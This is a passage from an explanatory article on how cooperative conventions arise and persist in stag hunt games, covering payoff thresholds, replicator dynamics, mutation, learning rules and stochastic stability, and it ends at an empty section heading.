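# How cooperation becomes the convention in stag hunt games

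## The stag hunt and how a population playing it changes

The stag hunt is a model of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player either joins a hunt for a stag, which succeeds only if others join too, or hunts hare alone, which brings in less food but needs no help. Everyone eats best when everyone hunts stag, but a player who expects the others to hunt hare does best to hunt hare too. Philosophers, economists and biologists use the game to study how groups come to cooperate, or fail to, when cooperation benefits people only if enough of them take part.

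The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau imagined early hunters who all understood that, to catch a stag, each had to keep to his post. If a hare passed within reach of one of them, he would go after it without scruple. The philosopher Brian Skyrms added payoffs in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields 0. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare, meaning that in each case neither hunter gains by changing only their own action.

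Skyrms proposed the game as a model of the social contract, the real or imagined arrangement by which people leave a "state of nature" for an ordered society. Both the state of nature and the contract have to be equilibria, because otherwise the first would be easy to leave and the second would not last. Working for the contract is risky, because the others may not join in, while staying put carries no risk. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two neighbours draining a shared meadow. Hume thought that two neighbours could manage it, because each can see that the project collapses without him, but that a thousand people could not.

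A group that settles on one of the two equilibria has a convention in the sense the philosopher David Lewis defined in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words could have their meanings by convention when nobody met to agree on them. On his first definition, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, expects everyone else to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do. Driving on the right is an example. Past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to conform. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account and the work that followed it arguably remain the received view in philosophy.

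Lewis used Rousseau's hunters as an example and counted both outcomes as conventions. Hunters who always stay with the hunt follow one, and hunters who always split up to catch rabbits follow another, even though they eat badly. Counting both is harder under his later, stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out. It requires that, when all but one person conform, everyone would want the last person to conform too. The philosopher Seumas Miller objected that a hare hunter has no such wish. If two hare hunters compete for the same hares, each would prefer the other to hunt stag.

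A looser definition avoids the problem and suits large populations better. Under it, a convention is a way of acting that nearly everyone follows and that each person wants to follow as long as the others do. The economist Robert Sugden similarly defined conventions by their stability. Once established, a convention in his sense can resist people who try to start a different one.

### Payoffs and the three games

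Four numbers describe any two-player game in which both players face the same two choices. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) | R | S |
| Defect (hare) | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The names fit the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt, where "defecting" only means playing safe. What matters is the order of the four numbers, because it fixes the best reply to each thing the other player might do. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, separate three kinds of cooperative dilemma by best reply:

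- In a stag hunt, R > T ≥ P > S. The best reply is to match the other player, and both do better at stag.
- In a snowdrift game, also called chicken or hawk-dove, T > R > S > P. The best reply is the opposite of what the other player does.
- In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, though both would gain from mutual cooperation.

In the snowdrift game, a drift has trapped two people at opposite ends of a road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. The prisoner's dilemma is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make it accessible to psychologists.

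Five sets of payoffs are enough to compare the games.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Payoff advantage g(x) | Share at which g(x) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3x − 2 | 2/3 |
| Stag hunt, R = 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5x − 2 | 2/5 |
| Stag hunt, R = 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7x − 2 | 2/7 |
| Snowdrift game | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 − 3x | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 − x | none |

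The main stag hunt is Skyrms's example with one change. Two hare hunters now compete for hares and get 2 each, while a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag has no competition and still gets 3. Skyrms allowed for this variation and still called the result a stag hunt. The payoffs for the other two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, are common in the literature. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) use them to introduce both games in *Evolutionary game theory*, and they also appear in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026).

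### The payoff advantage and the threshold

Now suppose that a large population plays one of these games, and that each person is equally likely to meet anyone else. Let x be the share who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, and so earns xR + (1 − x)S on average. A defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. Subtracting the second from the first gives the payoff advantage of cooperating:

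g(x) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)

In the main stag hunt this is x(4 − 3) + (1 − x)(0 − 2), or 3x − 2. If 60% of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 2.4 on average and a hare hunter 2.6, so hare pays better. At 70% the figures are 2.8 and 2.7, and stag pays better. The crossover is the threshold x*, the share at which the two actions earn the same. Setting g(x) to zero and solving for x gives:

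x* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The formula depends on only two differences. P − S is what a hare hunter would lose by switching to stag while the others stay with hare. R − T is what a stag hunter would lose by switching to hare while the others stay with stag. In the main stag hunt these are 2 and 1, so the threshold is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. Raising R to 6 makes the second difference 3 and lowers the threshold to 2/5. With R = 8 the threshold is 2/7, and with R = 20 it is 2/19. It never reaches zero, however large the stag, because a lone stag hunter still gets nothing.

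The threshold can also describe one person's decision. If a player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability x, then x* is the lowest probability at which hunting stag is worthwhile. In the main game, x* is two-thirds.

In the snowdrift game, unlike the stag hunt, cooperating gives the higher payoff only when fewer than a third of the population cooperates, because 1 − 3x is positive below x = 1/3 and negative above it. The population therefore returns to x = 1/3 from either side. Players there get 5/3 on average, well below the 3 they would get if everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, g(x) is −1 when nobody cooperates and −2 when everybody does. Defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the share of cooperators, and the formula for x* gives −1, which is not a possible share.

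Neither the snowdrift game nor the prisoner's dilemma gives a population two conventions to choose between. In the snowdrift game, each person wants to do what most others are not doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, people have the same reason to defect whether or not others do, so their behaviour does not depend on expectations in the way Lewis had in mind.

The prisoner's dilemma can nevertheless turn into a stag hunt if the same two players meet repeatedly. Skyrms worked through a case with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, in which each round has a 60% chance of leading to another, so an encounter lasts 2.5 rounds on average. If players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, the payoffs over the whole encounter become R = 7.5, S = 4, T = 7 and P = 5. This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3, the same as in the main table. A player who expects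 the other to cooperate now does better by cooperating too, so the remaining obstacle is trust.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways one equilibrium can be better than another. The payoff-dominant convention gives everyone a higher payoff when all follow it. In a stag hunt this is always stag, since R is greater than P. The risk-dominant convention is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare. At even odds in the main game, stag earns an average of 2 and hare 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. Stag's average rises to 3 in the variant with R = 6 and to 4 in the variant with R = 8, while hare's stays at 2.5, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in these variants. In general, stag is risk-dominant when the threshold x* is below one half.

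Some writers use "risk-dominant" more loosely. Roca and colleagues describe the risk-dominant action as the better one if the other player defects. Hare fits that description in every stag hunt, including the one with R = 8. In their own example, with R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, both actions earn an average of 3.5 at even odds, so neither is risk-dominant by the usual definition. The distinction matters because risk dominance in the usual sense often predicts which convention a population keeps over the long run.

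### Selection and mutation

Selection is any process that makes actions with higher payoffs more common. The biologist John Maynard Smith reinterpreted game theory so that payoffs are offspring and animals inherit their actions instead of choosing them. Actions that lead to more surviving young then spread through the population, without any animal having to understand the game. In a society, selection can happen within a lifetime, as people copy those who are doing well or drop what has worked badly for them. Skyrms used the standard equation for change under selection, which biologists had developed for reproduction, as a model of cultural evolution.

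In the main stag hunt, selection moves the population towards all stag if the share of stag hunters is above the threshold, and towards all hare if it is below. A population that starts with 70% stag hunters moves to all stag. One that starts with 60% moves to all hare, where everyone earns 2, even though the average payoff was about 2.5 at the start. A convention is established once its share has passed the threshold above which selection favours it.

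How people learn can change this. If each person compares their own catch only with that of the partner they have just met, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter sees 0 against 3 and may well switch. A hare hunter never sees a partner do better, because two hare hunters get the same and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hare would then spread even in a population with 90% stag hunters, where stag hunters catch more on average. Roca and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, details of how individuals interact and update can change the results qualitatively.

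Mutation is a random change of action that does not depend on payoff. In biology it may be a copying error in a gene. In a society it may be a mistake, an experiment or the arrival of a newcomer who does not know the local custom. Roca and colleagues note that migration between separate groups has the same mathematical description.

Skyrms concluded that selection without mutation cannot move a population of hare hunters to the stag equilibrium, because hare hunters always earn more when nearly everyone hunts hare. The share of stag hunters has to pass the threshold by chance. In the main game, two-thirds of the population must switch to stag against their own interest, while just over one-third switching to hare is enough to undo an all-stag convention. With R = 8, the first figure falls to two-sevenths and the second rises to five-sevenths.

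### Two meanings of concentration

Researchers may call a population "concentrated" on a convention in either of two senses. In the first, most people are doing the same thing at a given moment. The sum of the squared shares measures this and equals x² + (1 − x)², where x is the share hunting stag. It is 1 when everyone acts alike and 0.5 when the population splits evenly. It is 0.82 whether 90% hunt stag or 90% hunt hare, because it does not depend on which action is more common.

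With continuing mutation, a population never settles permanently. Its long-run distribution is the fraction of time it spends in each state. The distribution is concentrated if the population spends nearly all its time in or near one state. Theorists usually study how the distribution changes as mutation becomes rare.

A population can act almost uniformly at almost any moment without staying near one state over the long run, and the reverse is also possible. Skyrms described a small group in which everyone interacts with one central figure, the Huntsman, who changes his mind much less often than the rest. When he switches, the others follow within about two rounds, so nearly everyone acts alike nearly all the time. Yet over the long run the group spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hare. A large population playing the snowdrift game stays close to one-third cooperators,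 so its long-run distribution gathers around a single state, but the sum of squared shares there is only 5/9.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematician can prove what a set of payoffs and a rule for changing actions imply for every starting point, but the proof does not show that any real population follows the rule. The standard equation for selection also assumes an infinitely large population that mixes at random and has no mutation, and no real group meets any of these conditions exactly.

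When the algebra becomes too hard, researchers can use computer simulation to drop such assumptions, for instance by placing players on a network. Each run covers only particular payoffs and a particular rule, so its result may not hold if either changes.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the payoffs and can change one thing at a time, so they can test whether people respond to the threshold at all. But the groups are usually small and the sessions short, which makes it difficult to study a convention that might take generations to shift. Field observation covers real stakes and much longer periods. Its main weakness is that the observer has to infer from what the participants gain and lose whether a case is a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game.

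## Why a convention spreads faster once it passes its threshold

The threshold x* determines whether selection moves a population toward stag or hare, but the speed depends on how people change their behavior. If they copy others who earn more, a stag convention spreads faster after it passes the threshold, because each new stag hunter makes hunting stag a little more rewarding for everyone else. Below the threshold, each person who switches to hare makes hunting stag a little less rewarding, which speeds the shift to hare.

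### From copying to an equation

Suppose that people occasionally compare payoffs with someone picked at random. If the other person did better, they switch to that person's action with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Otherwise they keep their own. Dirk Helbing described this rule, known as proportional imitation, in 1992.

Under this rule the share of stag hunters can change only when two people who act differently compare results. The chance that a hare hunter looks at a stag hunter is (1 − x)x, and the chance that a stag hunter looks at a hare hunter is the same. When stag pays more, hare hunters switch at a rate proportional to the payoff advantage g(x), and stag hunters stay put. When hare pays more, g(x) is negative and only stag hunters switch. Either way, the share of stag hunters changes at the rate

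dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x)

with time measured in units that make the constant of proportionality 1. This is the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection. Roca and colleagues credit it to Taylor and Jonker, who introduced it in 1978 to describe animal types that multiply in proportion to their payoffs. Copying and breeding therefore lead to the same mathematics. So, approximately, does a population in which nobody copies anyone and people simply repeat whatever has rewarded them, as Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, notes.

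The derivation above used average payoffs, which people may not know. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) showed that in a very large population the equation still holds if each person sees only the result of one recent game. In the main stag hunt with 70% hunting stag, a stag hunter gets 4 with probability 0.7, which is more than any hare hunter gets, and otherwise gets nothing. Weighted by the size of the payoff difference, the pull from hare to stag averages 0.91 and the pull from stag to hare averages 0.81. The difference is 0.1, which equals g(0.7).

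Two details of the copying rule matter here. People must normally compare their catch with that of someone from a different hunt, because comparing only with one's own partner favours hare. The chance of copying must also be proportional to the payoff gap, as Fontanari points out, or the replicator equation fails. For instance, if people copy anyone who did better, by however little, the threshold in the main stag hunt falls from two-thirds to one half, because a random stag hunter beats a random hare hunter with probability x and loses with probability 1 − x. This rule favours stag because it ignores how badly a failed stag hunt turns out.

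The equation also assumes that only a few people reconsider at any moment. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) starts from three models, including proportional imitation, in which a population changes in steps. All three lead to the replicator equation as the steps shrink, but with larger steps they behave very differently from one another, even in the simplest games.

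### Log-odds and the payoff advantage

The speed dx/dt mixes two things: how much better stag pays, and how often unlike people meet. The second is the factor x(1 − x), which is 0.25 in an evenly split population and close to zero when nearly everyone acts alike. To separate them, take the odds of cooperation, x/(1 − x), which is the number of stag hunters per hare hunter. At 70% stag the odds are 7 to 3, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds changes at the rate

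d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = (dx/dt)/x + (dx/dt)/(1 − x) = (dx/dt)/(x(1 − x)) = g(x)

So the log-odds of cooperation grow at exactly the rate g(x), and the number of opportunities to copy drops out of the equation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats log-odds as the equation's natural coordinates and compares the dynamics to learning from evidence. The share of the population using an action corresponds to the probability a reasoner assigns to a hypothesis, and the action's payoff above the average corresponds to the rate at which evidence for the hypothesis arrives.

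If an action had a constant advantage of 0.1, its log-odds would grow by 0.1 per unit of time, so its odds would double about every 7 units. Its share would follow the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and then levels off.

In the main game, the advantage of hunting stag is 3x − 2, where x is the share of stag hunters, so each additional percentage point of stag hunters adds 0.03. The slope of 3 is the sum of the two differences that set the threshold, R − T = 1 and P − S = 2. Both differences are positive in every stag hunt, so the advantage always rises as more players hunt stag.

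### How fast stag takes over, and how fast it collapses

The time a population needs to move from one share to another is the integral of 1/(x(1 − x)g(x)) between those shares. The table gives these times for the main stag hunt.

| Share hunting stag | Payoff advantage g(x) | Speed dx/dt | Time to reach the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.53 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.021 | 2.42 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.064 | 1.47 |
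| 90% | 0.70 | 0.063 | 2.74 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.010 | |

Cooperation spreads slowly just above the threshold. Growing from 67% to 70% of the population takes longer than growing from 70% to 80%, which takes about 2.42 units of time. Going from 80% to 90% takes only 1.47, even though the odds have to rise further. If the advantage of cooperating had stayed at its initial 0.1, going from 70% to 90% would have taken about 13.5 units instead of 3.9.

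Above the threshold, the share of the population hunting stag grows faster and faster until it reaches about 85%. Its growth then slows because few hare hunters remain to be converted. The log-odds of hunting stag keep growing faster throughout, at a rate of 0.7 when 90% hunt stag and close to 1 as the share approaches 100%.

Below the threshold, each stag hunter who switches to hare makes stag less rewarding for the rest. A population that starts with 60% hunting stag takes 1.24 units of time to fall to 50%, and only 0.63 more to fall to 40%. Hare spreads fastest when about 26% still hunt stag, and its top speed is more than three times stag's. This is because hare's payoff advantage reaches 2 when nobody hunts stag, while stag's never exceeds 1. A population starting at 60% falls below 4% in the time one starting at 70% takes to reach 90%.

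This collapse makes nearly everyone poorer, even though each person who switches is copying someone better off. The average payoff falls from 2.48 when 60% of people hunt stag to about 1.92 when one person in six still does and catches almost nothing. It then rises to 2 when everyone hunts hare.

As Roca and colleagues recount, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proved that the mean fitness of a population never falls in a model where each type's fitness does not depend on what the others are doing. In a stag hunt, fitness does depend on what others do. A hunter who switches from stag to hare lowers a partner's payoff by 4 if the partner still hunts stag, and by 1 if the partner hunts hare, since the two now compete. The copying rule does not take these losses into account because they fall on the partner, not on the hunter who switches.

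### The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma

The same equation covers the other two games. Only g(x) changes.

In the snowdrift game g(x) is 1 − 3x, so cooperation becomes less attractive as it spreads. Its advantage is 0.7 when 10% of the population cooperates, 0.4 at 20% and 0.1 at 30%. Going from 10% to 20% takes 1.47 units of time, and going from 20% to 30% takes 2.42. These are the same two times as in the stag hunt, in the opposite order. With these payoffs, the share of defectors in the snowdrift game follows the main stag hunt's equation with the sign reversed, so a snowdrift population approaches two-thirds defectors along the same path that a stag hunt population takes away from two-thirds stag, but in reverse.

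*Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) gives a formula for the snowdrift game's resting point that is equivalent to the stag hunt's threshold formula. Only the signs of the two payoff differences are reversed, which makes the snowdrift game's mixture stable.

That mixture may not last if people can choose how much to contribute. Sasaki and Okada let each player do any amount of work from none to the maximum, and let the amounts change by small mutations. When some players began at the maximum and the others at none, the two groups merged at an intermediate amount more often than they stayed apart. The players then share the shovelling and don't need a convention for who does it.

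In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of defecting falls from 2 to 1 as defection takes over, because there are fewer cooperators left to exploit. Defection still grows from any starting share above zero, but it slows down, taking 0.43 units of time to go from 70% to 80% of the population and 0.71 to go from 80% to 90%. Stag takes longer to go from 70% to 90% but speeds up as it spreads.

A population playing a prisoner's dilemma therefore ends up as concentrated on one action as one playing a stag hunt, but without any threshold or feedback, so near-uniform behaviour alone does not show that people are following a convention. The average payoff also falls in the prisoner's dilemma, from 3 to 1, and no starting share of cooperators would have prevented this.

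### Why an S-shaped curve is weak evidence

In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of defectors, starting from 1%, follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises ever more steeply until about 42% defect, then more slowly, even though nobody in this population cares about doing what others do. Selection produces this shape for almost any behavior that starts rare and has a higher payoff, because there are few people to copy at the start and few left to convert at the end.

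In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, the economist Peyton Young (2009) examined more generally which adoption curves different mechanisms can produce when people differ in any way. Under inertia, people hear of something new and take their time to act on it. However much their delays vary, the adoption curve is steepest at the start and has no S-shape. Under contagion, people adopt when they come into contact with someone who already has. Under social thresholds, they adopt once enough of the group has. Under social learning, they adopt once they have enough evidence that earlier adopters have benefited.

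Young plotted two adoption curves that look almost the same. In one, the share of adopters p grows at the rate p^1.2(1 − p). Dividing this rate by p(1 − p) leaves p^0.2, which rises as adoption spreads, as the advantage of stag does. The other curve comes from the Bass model, a standard contagion model in marketing, in which people hear about a product from its users at one rate and from outside sources such as advertisements at a much lower rate. In the Bass model, popularity doesn't make the product more attractive.

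Dividing the speed of adoption by p(1 − p) distinguishes contagion from the replicator equation. Young proved that in any contagion model with some outside source of information, this ratio falls throughout, however much people vary in their exposure, so contagion cannot accelerate after half the population has adopted. Under the replicator equation the ratio is g(x), which rises in a stag hunt, and in the main game adoption keeps accelerating until it reaches 85%. An adoption curve that is still getting steeper at 70% is therefore evidence against contagion.

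Threshold and social-learning models can also produce a rising ratio, so it does not prove coordination. Young warned that his method does not identify the mechanism and cannot replace good data on individuals. His models also assume that nobody gives up the innovation, whereas stag hunters can go back to hunting hare.

In the main stag hunt game, selection spreads stag hunting only once more than two-thirds of the population hunts stag. If an observed adoption curve climbs smoothly from almost no one to almost everyone, something other than selection with fixed payoffs must explain the early rise. The stag may have become more valuable over time, or people may have had different thresholds from the start, with the boldest switching first.

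Differences between people can produce a similar pattern of adoption. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, compared social learning with a model in which people have different thresholds for adopting, for instance because some are richer. Both models fitted the typical course of adoption and its typical spread across a region, so they concluded that only further information about the particular case could show how much social learning and differences in thresholds had each contributed.

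Jansson simulates an example without payoffs, in which diners choose among five restaurants in proportion to how many guests each already has. Some restaurants become busier than others, but which one is busiest changes during the evening. If diners favour popular restaurants more than proportionately, one comes to dominate, although its food is no better. Jansson's general point is that reproducing a pattern in a model shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce it, not that it was the actual cause.

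### Several equally good conventions

Many conventions have no equivalent of stag, an option that is better for everyone if all choose it. It matters little which word people use for a thing or which side of the road they drive on, as long as they agree. Suppose there are several such options, and a person earns 1 on meeting someone who uses the same option and 0 otherwise. The payoff to an option is then its share of the population, and the average payoff is the sum of the squared shares, which is the measure of concentration introduced earlier.

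With more than two actions, the replicator equation has each share grow in proportion to its payoff minus the average. Write H for the sum of the squared shares x₁² + x₂² + …, which is also the average payoff. Each share changes at the rate xᵢ(xᵢ − H), so

dH/dt = 2(x₁²(x₁ − H) + x₂²(x₂ − H) + …) = 2((x₁³ + x₂³ + …) − H²)

The bracket on the right is the variance in payoff across the population, which is the average of the squared payoffs minus the square of the average payoff. Concentration therefore rises at a rate equal to twice this variance. It stops rising only when every option still in use has the same share, and even a slight imbalance then makes it rise again.

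Suppose three options start with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. H is 0.345, so the two larger options grow and the smallest shrinks, but H rises at only 0.007 per unit of time. By the time the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, H is 0.46 and rises at 0.065, about nine times as fast. The middle option's share is now below H, so it is shrinking too. The option that starts largest has no advantage except its lead, but it always wins under this rule because the ratio of its share to any other keeps growing.

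In a stag hunt, concentration, measured as the sum of squared shares, can fall before it rises. When a population that starts at 60% stag converges on hare, it passes through an even split, so concentration drops from 0.52 to 0.5 and then climbs to 1. Selection is guaranteed to increase concentration from the start only when the options are equally good.

### Adding mutation

Now suppose that each person also mutates to the other action at a rate u. Stag hunters leave at the rate ux and hare hunters join them at the rate u(1 − x), so mutation adds u(1 − 2x) to the equation:

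dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x) + u(1 − 2x)

*Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* derives equations of this kind, with a selection term and a mutation term, from the behaviour of individuals who sometimes imitate others and sometimes change strategy spontaneously. The mutation term always pushes the population towards an even split. Near an all-stag convention, mutation turns more stag hunters into hare hunters than the reverse, because there are almost no hare hunters to switch. The share of stag hunters therefore settles where the losses to mutation balance the gains from selection.

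| Mutation rate u | Hare convention settles at | Threshold | Stag convention settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% stag | 67% | 100% stag |
| 0.05 | 3% stag | 70% | 94% stag |
| 0.10 | 5% stag | 76% | 85% stag |
| 0.12 | 6% stag | none | none |

In the main stag hunt, mutation lowers the share of stag hunters at which the stag convention settles and raises the threshold. The two values meet at about 81% when the mutation rate u is about 0.107. Above that rate the stag convention no longer exists, and a population in which everybody hunts stag shifts to the hare convention.

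Raising the mutation rate u from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the share hunting stag by only nine percentage points, but a slight further increase lowers it by nearly eighty. Returning u to 0.10 does not restore the convention, because the population is now far below the threshold.

Whether the convention survives depends on how large u is relative to the strength of selection. The figure of 0.107 applies when an advantage of 1 raises the log-odds by 1 per unit of time. If people seldom compare results, selection is slower and a smaller turnover of newcomers would be enough to destroy the convention.

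The hare convention in the main game survives any amount of mutation, because mutation alone can bring the population no further than an even split, where hare still has the higher payoff. In the variant with R = 8, the threshold is 2/7, below one half, so the stag convention is the one that survives any amount of mutation. The hare convention disappears once the mutation rate u exceeds about 0.174, and a population of hare hunters then moves to a stag convention on its own. At lower rates, a population governed by the equation settles at whichever convention it started near. The equation leaves out the chance events that sometimes move a real group from one convention to the other.

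### How the learning rule changes the outcome

Instead of copying others, people may look at what everyone is doing and work out their own best choice, with or without mistakes. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024) studied a version with mistakes, called logit learning, in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*. When someone reconsiders, the odds that they choose stag are e^(βg(x)) to 1, where β measures how reliably they pick the better action. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost never err.

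Under this rule a population comes to rest where its log-odds equal βg(x). Gavin and colleagues proved that the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game each have exactly one resting point, whatever β is. Games like the stag hunt have one resting point when β is low and three when it is high, which are two conventions and a threshold between them. By their condition, this change happens in the main stag hunt at a β of about 3.11. At that value a person who stands to gain 1 by hunting stag does so about 96% of the time. If people are any less reliable than this, only the hare convention is left.

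Under logit learning, mistakes undermine stag more than hare, for the same reason that hare spreads faster. Someone who hunts hare by mistake in an all-stag population loses only 1, while someone who hunts stag by mistake among hare hunters loses 2, and logit learners make a mistake less often when it loses them more. With random mutation, both mistakes are equally common.

At the other extreme, people who reconsider always choose the better action, a rule known as best response. Above the threshold, everyone who reconsiders chooses stag, whether its advantage is 0.01 or 1, so the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 − x. The share playing stag then takes 0.41 units of time to rise from 70% to 80% and 0.69 to rise from 80% to 90%, so the spread slows. This is also Young's inertia curve, which is steepest at the start. Acceleration in a stag hunt therefore depends on people responding more strongly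 to a large payoff difference than to a small one, as they do when they copy in proportion to the difference.

Both rules nevertheless lead to the same convention from the same starting share in any game with two actions, as Golman and Page (2009) noted in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*. This holds when players copy in proportion to average payoffs, but not for every kind of copying. If players instead copy anyone who did better, the threshold moves to one half.

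The two rules differ when there are several stags to choose from. Golman and Page give an example with two. A hare hunter always earns 3. Someone who hunts either kind of stag earns 1 plus 5 times the share of the population hunting the same kind, so stag hunters earn as much as hare hunters when 40% of the population hunts their kind of stag. If 38% hunt the first stag, 30% the second and 32% hare, hunters of the first stag earn 2.9, hunters of the second earn 2.5 and hare hunters earn 3.

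Hare pays best at first, so under best response everyone who reconsiders switches to hare, and the population ends up all hare. Under copying, the first stag grows too, because its payoff of 2.9 is above the average of 2.81. It gains at the expense of the second stag, soon passes 40%, and from then on pays more than hare. Golman and Page proved that in such games copying leads to cooperation whenever best response does, and also from some starting points where best response fails. Copying can succeed from those points because it lets a moderately successful form of cooperation survive until it becomes the best option.

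Golman and Page then made some cooperative actions "naive", meaning that a predatory action can rob those who take them. Their example is neighbours who agree to look after each other's animals in a place where nobody can trust the others to keep watch. At first, predation may have the highest payoff, so best responders become predators. While they drive out the naive cooperators, nobody switches to the other cooperative actions, which become rarer. By the time there is no one left to rob, hunting hare may be the best choice.

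Larger rewards widen the gap between copying and best response. As the rewards of cooperation grow without limit, copying leads to a sound form of cooperation from almost any starting point, even if the rewards of predation grow too. Under best response, almost every starting point leads to hunting hare if the rewards of predation grow faster than those of cooperation.

Adding cooperative actions can also make cooperation less likely. If the payoff from hare is more than three times a lone cooperator's, almost every starting point leads to hare under both rules as the number of cooperative actions increases. Turning a naive action into a sound one helps best responders but can hurt a population of copiers, because the improved action raises the average payoff, and the payoff of another cooperative action that was growing may now fall below that average.

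These results describe what would happen if a whole population followed one rule. Golman and Page do not claim that people do, or that copying is better in every game. They cite experiments by Cheung and Friedman in which learning from beliefs about others fitted behaviour better than the replicator equation did, and other work in which the rules were almost impossible to tell apart. As evidence for copying, they cite a survey by Joseph Henrich, which found that the adoption of innovations commonly follows an S-shaped curve, as copying predicts and best response does not. Young's analysis weakens that evidence considerably, because people who never copy success can also produce S-shaped curves if their thresholds differ. Golman and Page concluded only that people take some account of how others act.

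## Which convention lasts when mutation never stops

The mutation term in the equation moves the same small fraction of people in every unit of time, but in a group of ten or forty, the number who change action varies from one period to the next. Usually few people change, and selection soon brings the group back. Very rarely, so many change at once that the group crosses its threshold, and selection then moves it to the other convention. If mutation never stops, every convention eventually ends this way. Some end much sooner than others, so the group spends more time at one convention than at the other.

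### Stability when disturbances keep coming

Biologists usually test stability by considering one small disturbance at a time. An action is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, once nearly everyone uses it, selection eliminates any small group of mutants who do something else. Stag and hare both pass this test in every stag hunt, so the test does not determine which one to expect.

In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Foster and Young pointed out that evolutionary stability does not capture long-run stability in a population that random events keep disturbing. They defined a form of stability for such populations and showed that it differs from both evolutionary stability and being an attractor, a state to which the population returns from nearby. According to Imhof (2005), theirs seems to be the first continuous-time replicator model to include random shocks.

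A state is stochastically stable if the fraction of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as the mutation rate approaches zero. Without mutation, the population would stay forever at the first convention it reached. Rare mutations occasionally move it between conventions, but it usually spends almost all of its time at one of them.

### Ten students and two kinds of computer

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) turned this idea into a method that needs little more than counting. It gives the example of ten students in a dormitory, each using one of two kinds of computer. Students meet at random and can work together if their computers match. Each earns 2 if both have the better computer, 1 if both have the worse one, and nothing if their computers differ.

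The model rests on three assumptions. The first is inertia, so students do not all replace their computers as soon as switching would benefit them. The second is myopia. A student who replaces a computer picks the kind that is doing better now, without guessing what the others will buy next. The third is mutation, meaning that a student occasionally leaves and a newcomer arrives with either kind of computer. These events are independent of one another, and their probability does not depend on which computers the other students use.

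Suppose three students have the better computer. Each of them can work with two others, for a total of 4, while each of the remaining seven can work with six others, for a total of 6. Because the worse computer gives a higher total, the three will eventually switch to it. If four students have the better computer, the totals are 6 and 5, and everyone moves to the better one. So four of the ten students have to change at about the same time to end a convention of using the worse computer, and seven have to change to end a convention of using the better one.

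Suppose each student switches computers by mutation with probability ε in each period. For small ε, the chance that at least four of the ten switch in the same period is about 210ε⁴, and the chance that at least seven do is about 120ε⁷. The ratio of the first to the second is proportional to 1/ε³, which grows without limit as mutation becomes rarer. The fraction of time the students spend with the better computer therefore approaches 1.

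The computer they start with does not matter in the long run, because mutation can take the group from any number of users to any other, however improbable the jump. A process with this property has exactly one long-run distribution and approaches it from every starting point.

Peyton Young published a similar model in the same year, with less well-informed players. Different people play the game each time, and each knows only part of what others did in the past. They choose the best reply to what they know but occasionally make a mistake. Here too, the result depends on how many mistakes it takes to get from one convention to another. An essay by Bokrantz applies the model to a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the same as in the main stag hunt.

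### Counting mutations in the stag hunt

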